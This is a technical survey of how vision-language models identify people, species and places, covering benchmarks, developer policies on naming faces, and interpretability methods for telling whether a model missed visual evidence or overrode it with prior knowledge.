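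A model can name a person, species or place from a visible clue, such as a caption, a name tag or a marking listed in a guide that the user supplied. It can also match a face, a bird or a building to something it learned in training. A woman wearing a name badge can be named either way. Other clues, such as a football shirt with a number but no name, identify the player only to someone who remembers who wore that number, so a rule has to state whether the clue must contain the name itself.

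### How many identities a model remembers

A model that never learned a building's name can't name it from memory, even without a rule against doing so. A tester therefore needs to know first what the model can name when the rule doesn't apply. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with 3,500 questions in nine categories, each asking for the name of something in a picture.

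The researchers excluded pictures with labels, watermarks or other text that revealed the answer, and questions that needed arithmetic or a second fact. Answers had to be exact, so "dog" was wrong for a Bichon Frise. To stop models from answering by remembering a particular photograph, they discarded images that nearly matched ones in two large public collections and replaced them with video screenshots.

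The table gives F-scores for five of the sixteen models, all released by early 2026. The overall score leaves out people.

| Model | Overall | Nature | Places and buildings | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 45.1 | 44.7 | not scored |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 36.5 | not scored |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7 | 24.3 | 29.1 | not scored |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 |

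The F-score gives some credit to a model that declines to answer instead of guessing. If A is accuracy over all questions and C is accuracy over the questions that the model attempted, the published scores fit

F = 2AC / (A + C).

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 24.5% of all questions correctly (A) and 29.3% of those it attempted (C), and the harmonic mean of the two is 26.7%. It declined 16.3% of the questions, more than any other model. Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as those of a model that answers only when certain, but it was wrong on about 71% of the questions it attempted.

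The models' stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports that Gemini 3 Pro stated 95% or higher confidence on more than 85% of the questions, so a rule that lets a model name a subject "only if sure" would exclude very few answers.

The scores understate how often these models recognise things in ordinary use, because the researchers dropped every question that all five of their screening models answered correctly, along with some other easy ones. For 28% of the remaining questions, none of the five models could give the correct answer. The ranking at the top also needs some caution, because the benchmark comes from Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to check the questions.

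On WorldVQA, eight of the sixteen models scored higher on nature than overall, although Zhou and colleagues describe nature as a weak area in which models often say "flower" instead of naming the species. WorldVQA counts "flower" as a failure, but it is a good answer when a model is told not to use remembered identities. A high WorldVQA score shows that a model can recall many names, but not whether it can keep them out of an answer.

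### What developers allow with people

WorldVQA has about 500 questions about people, but Zhou and colleagues left them out of the overall scores because the closed models refused so many of them. These models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The version described in *WorldVQA*, a documentation page for the benchmarking tool EvalScope, has 3,000 questions and none about people, so its scores don't measure performance in this category.

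Developers train models to refuse to identify people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes safety tests of the company's first widely released model with vision. These included tests on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees, who represented private individuals. The model refused to identify people more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reduced its accuracy at naming them to 0%.

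OpenAI also recorded a drawback of this policy for blind and partially sighted people who were testing the model through the app Be My Eyes. Many wanted to know what the people around them, or in family photographs, looked like. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces and other visible features without giving names. This plan is close to the identity rule, the strictest of the four image-only rules, but applies only to people.

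OpenAI (2025) reported newer refusal rates in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. The adversarial requests were deliberate attempts to get the model to break the rule. An "ungrounded inference" is a conclusion the picture cannot support, such as a woman's job when nothing in the picture indicates it.

| Requests the model should refuse | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a person, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
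| Identify a person, adversarial | 95% | 88% | 77% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 92% | 81% | 82% |

All three models scored 100% on ordinary requests to identify a person, so for that rule they differ only on the adversarial requests. The card does not give the number of photographs or separate the results for famous and unknown people, which makes it hard to say what a failure rate of 5% would mean in practice.

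These rates are also more than a year old. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a current model, describes a broader test of how often the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. A score on that test would not show how often the model names a person from their face.

Anthropic has a simpler rule. Its current guide to using images with Claude, *Vision*, says that the model "cannot be used to name people in images" and refuses to do so. Read literally, this rules out naming someone from a badge as well as from a face, since it makes no exception for visible clues. An earlier system prompt for Claude, quoted by Willison (2024), was more specific and told the model to respond as if it were "completely face blind". If a user said who was in the picture, Claude could discuss that person but not confirm that the picture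 showed them.

Both companies also restrict what their customers may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit customers from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes an Anthropic clause that forbids collecting or misusing biometric data without permission, including through facial recognition. These restrictions apply to whole systems, so a customer could break them even if the model never named anyone.

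OpenAI distinguished clues from remembered appearance most clearly in a rule about voices. According to the GPT-4o system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the model should identify a random person saying "four score and seven years ago" as Abraham Lincoln, but should refuse to identify a celebrity who says a random sentence. Recognizing a voice and linking the words to Lincoln both take world knowledge, but the rule excludes only the sound of the voice as evidence. The equivalent rule for pictures would exclude the face and let the model use legible words.

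### Checking a rule against naming people

To check such a rule, a tester needs images of both famous and unknown people, with each person shown with and without a visible clue. The unknown people can be volunteers. The expected answers below assume that the rule lets the model read a name tag.

| Picture | Answer that keeps the rule | What the picture tests |
|---|---|---|
| Famous person, no name tag | A description without a name | Whether the model names people from memory |
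| Famous person, name tag | The name on the tag | Whether the model refuses too much |
| Unknown person, no name tag | A description without a name | Whether the model invents a name |
| Unknown person, name tag | The name on the tag | Whether the model can read the tag |

Famous people are a poor test of whether a model can read the tag, because the name could also have come from memory. If the person is unknown, a correct name almost certainly came from the tag. Under Anthropic's stricter wording, none of the four answers should contain a name.

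The tester should ask several times and count two kinds of error separately: names given without a clue that the rule allows, and refusals to report such a clue. A model that refuses every question about a person makes no errors of the first kind, but it is useless for reading conference badges. The tester should also check any description the model gives in place of a name. Stating the person's profession when nothing in the picture shows it breaks the stored-facts rule, even if the description names nobody.

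A model may pass this test even if it recognises the people shown. OpenAI's accuracy tests gave GPT-4V five options, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. Its score of 0% therefore means that it was not answering, and does not show whether it knew the faces. Similarly, the "face blind" prompt instructed Claude to respond *as if* it could not recognise people.

With buildings or birds, a tester can first ask for the name without the rule, then test only the subjects that the model knows. This doesn't work for people if the model refuses to name them with or without the rule. Kimi K2.5's score of 50.9 on people shows that a VLM can learn many faces, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the closed models' refusals do not necessarily reflect gaps in their knowledge. But neither point establishes whether a particular closed model recognised the person in a given photograph. Testing a product's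 answers is enough to check that it doesn't name people, but it can't show that the model didn't recognise them. Someone who needs to prevent recognition would do better to blur the faces before the model receives the picture.

### Species and objects

A field guide lists the visible features of each bird species, and a reader identifies a bird by comparing it with those lists. Researchers have tried to build image classifiers that work the same way. Many used CLIP, a 2021 model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained to produce similar vectors (lists of numbers) for a picture and its caption. To classify a bird with CLIP, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cardinal" for each candidate species and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the picture's.

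Description-based classification replaces that one phrase with several, such as "cardinal, which has a red crest" and "cardinal, which has a black face". The score for species c is the average similarity between the picture and its phrases:

score(c) = (1/|D_c|) Σ sim(E(V), T(d)), summed over every phrase d in D_c.

D_c is the set of phrases for species c, |D_c| is the number of phrases in that set, E(V) is the vector for the picture, and T(d) is the vector for phrase d. The model chooses the species with the highest score, and that species' best-matching phrases look like the reasons for the choice.

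The crest and the face may not be the reasons CLIP identifies the bird correctly. Every phrase contains the word "cardinal", so the name affects every term in the average. CLIP could match the bird to its name and get the right answer even if the crest and the face made no difference. Three changes to the phrases can test this.

- Remove the names and leave only the descriptions. If accuracy collapses, the names were doing most of the work.
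- Swap the names, so that the cardinal's description appears under "blue jay". For a picture of a cardinal, a classifier that uses the descriptions should now choose "blue jay".
- Keep the names and replace the descriptions with irrelevant words. If accuracy barely changes, the descriptions added little.

PEEB, a 2024 classifier for birds and dogs, locates parts of the animal, such as the beak, crown and wings, and compares each with a written description, without using the animal's name. Users can define a new species by changing the descriptions, without retraining the model. Its developers also reported that CLIP did poorly with names that rarely appear online, such as the scientific names of birds, as one would expect if CLIP depended on familiar names.

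The same test works on a current VLM. The user supplies a written key with neutral labels and asks which species the picture shows. In the key, "Species A" has a red crest and a black face, and "Species B" has a blue crest and a white face. The user then swaps the two labels and asks again, and the model should now give the other label because it goes with the same description.

Neutral labels do not completely prevent a model from using what it remembers about a species. A VLM might recognise a cardinal, recall that cardinals have red crests and pick the matching description without checking the crest in the picture. It can do this because its language model can recall facts about a bird it has recognised, whereas CLIP has no such step. To rule out recall, a tester has to edit the picture, for example by making the cardinal's crest blue, or use a drawing of an invented bird. The model has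 no facts to recall about an invented species, so it must compare the picture with the key.

Written descriptions still help when the model also draws on memory, since distinctive visible details led to more correct identifications in Min and colleagues' tests. They help less when two species differ in a way that is hard to put into words, or when the picture does not show the deciding feature, so a key should include "cannot tell from this picture" as an answer. An inspector identifying a connector from a parts list needs that option for the same reasons.

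### Places

A photograph can reveal where it was taken through the scene, such as architecture, plants and road markings; through legible text, such as shop signs and number plates; or through metadata stored in the image file, which may include the exact coordinates. Only the scene and the text are visible, and a rule about visible features may exclude the text as well.

Metadata should not affect answers in the standard products, since OpenAI states in its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* that the model does not process original file names or metadata, and Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from images. A tester should still remove it, because a product built on these models may handle the file differently. A model with tools might also get a correct location from something other than the picture. According to OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini could search the web and analyse files with Python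 while they reasoned.

A test that separates the three sources could work as follows.

1. Remove the metadata, replace the file name with a number and turn off all tools.
2. Make a copy of each photograph with every piece of legible text covered.
3. Make a second copy with patches of the same size over areas that contain no text.
4. Ask the same question about all three versions, such as "Which country is this?"
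5. Score answers at a fixed level (country or city), and report famous landmarks separately from ordinary streets.

The contribution of text is the accuracy with the harmless patches minus the accuracy with the text covered. Comparing the text-covered copy with the untouched photograph would overstate that contribution, because any patch also hides some of the scene. The tester also has to decide what counts as text. A sign too blurred to read may still be recognisably in Thai script, which narrows the location to one country.

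Landmarks and unfamiliar streets test different abilities, so it is important to separate them. A model identifies the Eiffel Tower by remembering what it looks like. To locate an unfamiliar street, it has to combine general features, such as which side cars drive on, with what it knows about countries. Both tasks require world knowledge, so "use visible features only" can mean at most that every clue the model uses to determine the location must be visible in the photograph. The reasons a model lists are only weak evidence that it met this requirement.

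Published results cover parts of this test. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4V could usually locate a photo no more precisely than the city, and noted that even this could expose people who did not want their location known. WorldVQA excludes pictures with revealing text, so its scores for places and buildings come from appearance alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 46.8. These scores measure how well a model names particular places, and it could do much better or worse at identifying the country of an ordinary street.

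### When a recognised subject brings stored facts with it

A model that recognises a building may recall where it stands even if the user has supplied different information. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that this happens more often when the model is given an image of the subject than when it is given the subject's name.

The researchers gave seven open models a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", and then asked where the tower is. One version of the question named the tower, and the other showed a picture of it. The full dataset has 37,970 such conflicts about celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each model, the researchers kept only the cases where it had identified the subject and given the correct fact without the false statement. The table gives the share of answers that matched the stored fact instead of the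 supplied statement.

| Model | Building's country, named | Building's country, pictured | Artist, work named | Artist, work pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.23% | 83.04% | 5.56% | 37.41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.59% | 2.94% | 13.10% | 6.67% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 88.76% | 98.88% | 25.93% | 74.54% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 91.11% | 98.33% | 37.40% | 84.73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.81% | 34.80% | 3.95% | 52.19% |
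| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.88% | 83.39% | 24.24% | 63.64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.17% | 55.51% | 14.52% | 24.45% |

Six of the seven models gave the stored answer more often for pictures on both questions. The exception was Gemma 3 27B. Its size alone cannot explain this, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed the gap. The gap also depended on the kind of fact. For celebrities' birth years, each model's two rates were within about three points of each other, and nearly all the answers followed the false statement.

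The model was not always breaking instructions when it answered from stored knowledge, because a prompt printed in the study tells it to use "the context information and your knowledge". That wording allows it to reject a false statement. The experiment therefore measures which source the model uses when both are allowed, and an explicit rule about which to use might give different rates. The experiment also limits answers to a few words, so the main results include no written reasoning.

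Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference to timing inside three of the smaller models. A language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, add stored facts to the tokens that represent a subject. When the subject is a written name, the model's attention connects it to the false statement early, which weakens the contribution of the later MLP layers. A picture needs more layers of processing before the model can connect it to the statement, and by then the MLP layers have already added the stored fact.

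Three interventions support this account. The researchers measured each model's preference as

M = log P(stored answer) − log P(supplied answer),

which is positive when the stored answer is more likely. Switching off groups of five MLP layers lowered M much more for pictures than for names. Blocking attention from the subject to the false statement raised M sharply for names but only slightly for pictures. Finally, they took the picture's representation from a late layer and inserted it at the first one, which gave the model a head start in recognising the subject. The share of stored answers fell close to the share for written names.

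The last result is the best evidence that timing matters. Switching off the MLP layers is harder to interpret, because it could also damage recognition, and a model that no longer recognises the tower has little basis for an answer except the statement. The account also doesn't explain how the early layers get the information about the subject's identity that they need to retrieve a fact about it. Venhoff and colleagues had found that late recognition makes models recall fewer facts from pictures. The two findings are compatible, because Paraselli and colleagues tested only facts that each model had already recalled.

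Step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap between pictures and names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reasoning gave the stored answer 42.64% of the time for pictures and 15.34% for names, a slightly wider gap than without it. Ministral 3 8B gave far fewer stored answers for both, but its gap stayed at about 31 points. Gemma 3 12B's gap narrowed, mainly because it gave more stored answers for names.

Putting a picture in the false statement helped more. The researchers replaced "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo" with a photograph of the tower and "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". All three models gave fewer answers from stored knowledge when the question used the same photograph. The effect was weaker when the question used a different photograph of the same subject. An archivist who wants a model to answer from a catalogue record could therefore try pairing the record with the same photograph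 used in the question, though the researchers tested only buildings' locations and celebrities' occupations.

Models can also keep a remembered name when the user supplies a different one. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, showed models a picture with a false name, such as the Empire State Building labelled "Eiffel Tower", then asked them to identify the subject. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its original answer 81% of the time and accepted the false name 15%. GPT-4o mini kept its answer 78% of the time and InternVL3-8B 48%.

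Because the label is wrong, most users are better served when the model keeps the name it remembers. This is a failure only if the model has been told to take names from labels. An archivist transcribing old captions needs that rule, since the errors are part of the record. The archivist can apply it by asking "What does the caption call this building?" rather than "What is this building?", which leaves the model to choose between the caption and its memory.

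## Finding whether the model failed to see or failed to use what it saw

A model that answers "four" when asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog could have failed in several places. The vision encoder might not have captured the extra leg. The language model might have received information about all five legs but never counted them. Or it might have counted five and still answered "four" because dogs usually have four legs. All of these failures produce the same wrong answer. A high bias rate doesn't distinguish them either, since a model that can't count the legs may also guess the usual number.

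The remedy depends on the cause of the error. If an inspector's model fails to report a missing bolt because the bolts are too small to make out, a closer photograph should help. It will help much less if the model already has the visual information and still answers as if the bracket were complete.

### Reading the count from the model's activations

Vo and colleagues looked for information about the extra leg in the activations of LLaVA-OneVision-S, which joins a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 500-million-parameter language model. They used linear probes, which classify an activation using a learned weighted sum of its values. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probes on 5,598 of them and tested on 696. They repeated the experiment with pictures of only the lower half of each animal and with plain pictures of four or five rectangles.

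| Source of the answer | Whole animal | Lower half of animal | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe on the projector's output | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The full model | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, so it was right about half the time without distinguishing four-legged from five-legged animals. A simple classifier could detect the extra leg from the encoder's output, so the encoder had kept that information, and most of it was still present in the last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge.

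The results on rectangles suggest that this conclusion is too strong. Rectangles have no usual number, yet the model fell 34 points short of the last-layer probe, compared with 39 points for whole animals. Much of the failure on animals could therefore be a general difficulty in turning visible parts into a number. The cropping results also suggest this, because cropping cut the share of five-legged animals labelled "four" to 78.30% but lowered overall accuracy as well.

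The probe also had an easier task than the model. It had thousands of labelled examples and only two possible answers, while the model could write any number. The model writes its answer from the last position in the sequence, but the probe's input was an average over all positions, so it could use information about the leg that stayed in the visual tokens and never reached the last position.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If only the five-legged animals went through an image editor, the probe might partly be detecting traces of editing. Passing the four-legged pictures through the same editor would test this. A tester should also try the probe on species that were not in its training data, and train a second probe on shuffled labels to confirm that it scores no better than chance.

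A probe that passes these checks still shows only that an outside classifier can extract the count from the model's activations. The model's later layers may never have learned to use the pattern the probe relies on.

### Redrawing the picture from the model's last layer

Because a probe trained on five-legged animals learns what to look for, Li and colleagues instead trained an image generator to redraw pictures from a VLM's visual tokens, using only ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They took the tokens after the VLM's last layer and trained a small connecting network along with the generator, leaving the VLM unchanged. They then gave the system the VLM's tokens for the altered animal images in VLMBias.

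Training the generator only on real photographs guards against leakage, where the generator supplies the altered detail itself. The generator should then tend to draw dogs with four legs, so if a fifth leg appears, it almost certainly came from the tokens.

Two people looked at each drawing and reported the animal, its colour and its number of legs. The altered number of legs was preserved in 93.4% of drawings from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% from both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, consistent with 85, 89 and 89 of the 91 animals respectively. All three models had scored close to zero when asked to count the legs. In smaller tests with 50 pictures for each property, 92–98% of drawings preserved the altered colour, relative size or relative weight.

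The drawings are better evidence than the linear probe that the leg reaches the language model. They don't show that the model had counted to five, because a person counted the legs in them. Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so details of a patch can pass through the whole network without any layer using them. The model also generates its answer from the last position in the sequence, and no part of it uses the final-layer visual tokens that Li and colleagues decoded. The drawings do show that the leg was available in earlier layers, since the last layer can't restore a lost detail, but they don't show what the model did with it.

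### Following the answer through the layers

The logit lens shows which answer a model favours at each layer. Normally, only the final layer's state goes through the matrix that scores every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point:

p_l = softmax(W σ(h_l)).

Here h_l is the state at the last position after layer l, σ is the model's final normalisation step, W is the word-scoring matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readings are approximate because W suits the final layer's format, so a middle layer may hold the answer in a form that the lens misses.

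Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, applied the lens to LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with 7 billion parameters. They built the Visual CounterFact dataset, and Li and colleagues later reused some of its pictures in WhatIfVis. For colour, the researchers chose objects with a well-known colour, found photographs of them on white backgrounds and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. For size, they paired objects that differ at least tenfold in real life and reversed the difference, so that a fly might be bigger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 pictures with altered colours and 877 with altered sizes, plus an ordinary version of each.

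The models were good at reporting the colours in a picture. When asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" about recoloured objects, they were right 82–84% of the time, hardly less than with ordinary pictures, and many of the errors were disagreements over similar hues, such as gold and orange. When asked what colour *most* strawberries are, they were right 84–87% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 38–47% with a recoloured one, because they often gave the colour in the picture instead.

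The lens results suggested how this happened in LLaVA-Next. On the "most" question, the usual colour often became more likely in the middle and later layers before the visible colour overtook it near the end. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which models start from the prior and later shift to the image, but it is clear in only one of the three models, LLaVA-Next. The leading answer changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's colour examples, compared with 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. In Janus-Pro, it moved towards the usual colour more often than away from it.

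Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used the lens on individual parts of each layer. Their dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, starts from 500 pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the", and two lists of words to complete it, one that fit common knowledge and one that fit the picture. The researchers dropped cases where the word that fit the picture was already more likely when the model wasn't given the picture, which left about 430 for each model.

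With the picture present, LLaVA-NeXT-7B favoured the common-knowledge word over the word that fitted the picture in only 27% of cases, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 24%. In LLaVA-NeXT, the attention blocks mostly favoured the word that fitted the picture, while the MLP layers tended to favour the common-knowledge word. The researchers then selected the 20 attention heads that most favoured each word, from 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma 3. The heads that favoured the picture's word gave about 60% of their attention to the image, roughly twice as much as the heads that favoured the common-knowledge word.

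A head that favours "sun" under the lens may still have no effect on the answer. To test this, Ortu and colleagues weakened the image attention of the heads that favoured the picture and strengthened the text attention of those that favoured common knowledge. The usual word then won in up to 74% of cases in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma 3. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

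They also suppressed the picture-favouring heads on POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is in a picture, and accuracy did not change. The researchers infer that the models use these heads only when the picture and stored knowledge conflict. But other heads might have been able to do the same work on POPE, so the result does not fully support this inference. A further test supports their account of where the conflicting evidence is in the picture. When they blanked the 10–30% of image patches that these heads attended to most, the share of usual words in LLaVA-NeXT rose sharply, while blanking random patches had little effect.

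### Why the image can win on colour and lose on legs

In these two studies the models usually answered from the picture, whereas in VLMBias they usually answered from the prior. Much of the difference probably depends on which property the question asks about. Li and colleagues found that the same six models tended to follow the picture on colour and the prior on counts. A new colour covers the whole object, and a single patch may be enough to identify it. An extra leg covers only a few patches, and the model has to combine it with the other legs to reach a number. No experiment has yet varied the size of the change and the need to combine patches separately, but a diagnosis for colour can't be assumed to hold for counts.

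The wording of the question also matters, but it can't explain the failures to count legs correctly, because VLMBias asks about "this animal" and similar wording favoured the picture in Visual CounterFact. WHOOPS-AHA! made it easier for the picture to outweigh world knowledge. Its sentences had no single right ending, and it represented the picture with whichever suitable word the model rated most likely, while a five-legged dog has only one correct leg count.

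Differences between models are a weaker explanation. The main VLMBias results come from large commercial models, while the studies in which models answered from the picture used open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. But LLaVA-OneVision-S is smaller than any of those, and it almost always answered "four". Backgrounds may contribute too, since Visual CounterFact shows objects on plain white and the models tested in VLMBias answered more accurately when the researchers removed the backgrounds.

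### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first run's, the copied activation carried something that the answer depends on.

Li and colleagues patched between WhatIfVis runs that differed only in the instruction to use or ignore the image, copying the attention blocks' output at the last position from one run into the other, several layers at a time. In all six models, a limited band of middle-to-upper layers controlled which answer the model gave. The band's location varied by model, and the widest, in Qwen3.5-4B, covered 12 layers.

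These experiments used fine-tuned models because the original models followed both instructions on too few examples for patching. Fine-tuning could have strengthened or even created the band. The result is therefore good evidence about how a model that follows both instructions switches between sources, but weaker evidence about why a model without this fine-tuning fails.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied the failure itself in models without this training. They trained a separate probe for each layer, this time on the last position in the prompt, to predict which number from 1 to 9 the picture showed. When the model gave the usual number instead of the correct one, a probe on at least one middle layer had put more than 50% probability on the correct number in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These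 figures count only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on held-out pictures.

These figures are probably the most useful for telling the two failures apart, because they come from the position where the model writes its answer. In roughly half of the smaller model's prior-matching errors, the right count was available there and the model didn't use it. In the other half, the probes didn't find the right count, so the model may never have formed it. The true split is uncertain, because a case qualified if any one of several layers passed the threshold, which makes false positives more likely, but a probe can also miss information that is present.

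The researchers next asked when this information starts to affect the answer, using 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of the ordinary pictures correctly but only 6 of the altered ones. For each pair and layer, they calculated

u = s(altered) − s(ordinary) and M = t(altered) − t(ordinary),

where s is the probe's score for the altered count minus its score for the usual count, and t is the same difference in the model's own output. If the model uses what a layer holds, pairs with a larger u should also have a larger M. The relationship was weak in layers 12–23, with a slope of 0.123, and much stronger in layers 24–35, with a slope of 0.876. Some increase is inevitable, because the last layers produce the output, but the change was abrupt rather than gradual. The link was also strongest in the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B.

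Finally, they patched Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the last position's state from the run on the altered picture into the run on the ordinary picture, one layer at a time. Copying it from an early layer had almost no effect. The average shift in t towards the altered count rose from 0.067 at the start of layer 27 to 0.227 after that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the output.

The last number, 0.301, measures the whole average effect of the edit on the model's preference, because copying the state at the output reproduces the altered picture's answer. If this shift is in the model's raw scores, it multiplies the odds of the altered count against the usual one by only about 1.35. About half of this small effect enters at layer 27. The patching located the part of the visual evidence that got through but didn't identify what held back the rest.

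The late layers seem to determine whether the model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. In Visual CounterFact, the visible colour often overtook the object's usual colour in the late layers of LLaVA-Next. In the leg and logo counts, readings from the late layers increasingly favoured the usual number.

### Evidence that some models do fail to see

Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to coarse properties such as colour and the number of large parts. They accept earlier findings that encoders discard fine textures and small objects, and their redrawn pictures also lost fine texture. The high survival rates for legs are therefore weak evidence that encoders preserve distant car badges, hairline cracks or small print.

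Sun and colleagues attribute some failures in the Qwen models to weak visual processing. Their best evidence comes from the VI-Probe controls, which contain no illusion for the models to recall. Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised the difference between two targets in only 10.72% of the altered controls, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 23.83%.

A failure on a control doesn't prove that the encoder lost the difference. In a plot of the 72-billion-parameter model's internal representations, pictures with different strengths of alteration formed clearly separate groups. The model seems to have had the information, at least for the larger changes, but its answers didn't reflect it. The smaller model's inconsistent answers to the opposite questions also explain part of its low score.

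The probes and redrawn pictures make it unlikely that the small models tested got the legs of large animals wrong because they lost visual detail. The rectangles and the VI-Probe controls suggest that a model may still fail to count or compare what it received, even without a misleading prior. Outside researchers can't run these internal tests on closed models such as GPT-5, so they can only use the models' answers to explain their errors.

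### Sorting errors by asking further questions

Most users can't inspect a model's activations, but they can ask it more questions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) does this for factual questions about people, landmarks, logos, paintings and wildlife. It tests four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, after removing every question that any of them could answer from a blank picture.

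They first checked recognition by asking, for example, "Is the plant in the image [plant name]?" with the right name and three wrong ones. The model passed only if it answered yes to the right name and no to the others. If it passed, they asked the original question, and if it got that wrong, they asked again with the subject's name in the question. Success the second time suggested that the model had learned the fact but couldn't recall it from the picture, and failure suggested that it hadn't learned the fact.

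| Outcome | Animals and plants | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Answered only when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Failed even when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

These results seem to conflict with those of Min and colleagues, who blamed most wrong answers on misidentified subjects. But the two studies used different models and questions, and measured recognition differently. Confirming a supplied name is easier than producing it, so the yes/no check finds fewer recognition failures. A model that can't tell a Pale Tussock Moth from a similar moth might still confirm the name after ruling out three unrelated insects.

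The researchers also degraded pictures with blur, noise and compression until the model stopped recognising the subject. Probes could tell these failures from failures on unfamiliar subjects very well, but only when the damage was artificial. It was much harder to separate facts the model lacked from facts it couldn't recall. The best probes averaged 53.5, compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

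When Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. This doesn't show that the diagnoses were right, because GPT-5 carried out the remedies, often by supplying the subject's name or relevant facts. That information would help the model answer many questions, whatever had caused the error. They treat the categories as practical labels, not as proof of a cause.

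Blurring the picture is another way to test a model without looking inside it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang blurred pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until outlines were unrecognisable, and counted how many answers never changed. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, about half didn't, and more than 90% of those were correct. These answers didn't depend on the detail lost to blurring, but the test can't show whether the model saw that detail in the clear picture and ignored it.

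### A procedure for diagnosing a wrong answer

For the five-legged dog, a tester can combine these methods as follows. The first four steps need only the model's answers.

1. Shrink the picture to the size that the model receives and show it to several people. If they can't count the legs, the picture is too poor for this test.
2. Replace the picture with the sentence "This dog has five legs" and ask how many legs the dog has. If the model still answers "four", it has a problem with following evidence that isn't limited to vision.
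3. Show control images of four and five posts, about as large and clear as the dog's legs. If the model fails, enlarge the posts. Success with larger posts suggests that the encoder had lost them, while continued failure points to counting.
4. If it passes, show invented animals with four and five legs of the same shape and size. Success on these and failure on the dog is good evidence that recognising a dog triggers the usual answer. Failure on both suggests that the model has trouble picking out legs.
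5. With access to the activations, train probes on the encoder's output and on the last position in the prompt, with the checks for editing traces and shuffled labels. If neither probe finds the fifth leg, the encoder has probably lost it. If only the encoder's probe does, the count probably never reached the place where the model writes its answer. If both do, the model probably had the count and didn't use it.
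6. Copy activations from a run in which the model correctly answered "five" for an invented animal into the run with the dog. If the answer changes to "five" at some layer, the count can control the answer from there, and the run with the dog had failed to supply it in a usable form.

A model may fail for several reasons, so the tester should repeat the steps on many pictures and report the share of errors in each category, including a category for errors the tests can't classify.

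## Changing the picture or giving the model tools to inspect it

If a model can count posts but miscounts a dog's legs, it probably has less trouble with counting than with ignoring what it knows about dogs. The user can hide the features that identify the animal or give the model a closer view of its legs. Neither approach requires changing the model, so both can be used with closed models. In tests, however, some of these changes mostly replaced the usual wrong answer with a different one.

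### Removing backgrounds and labels

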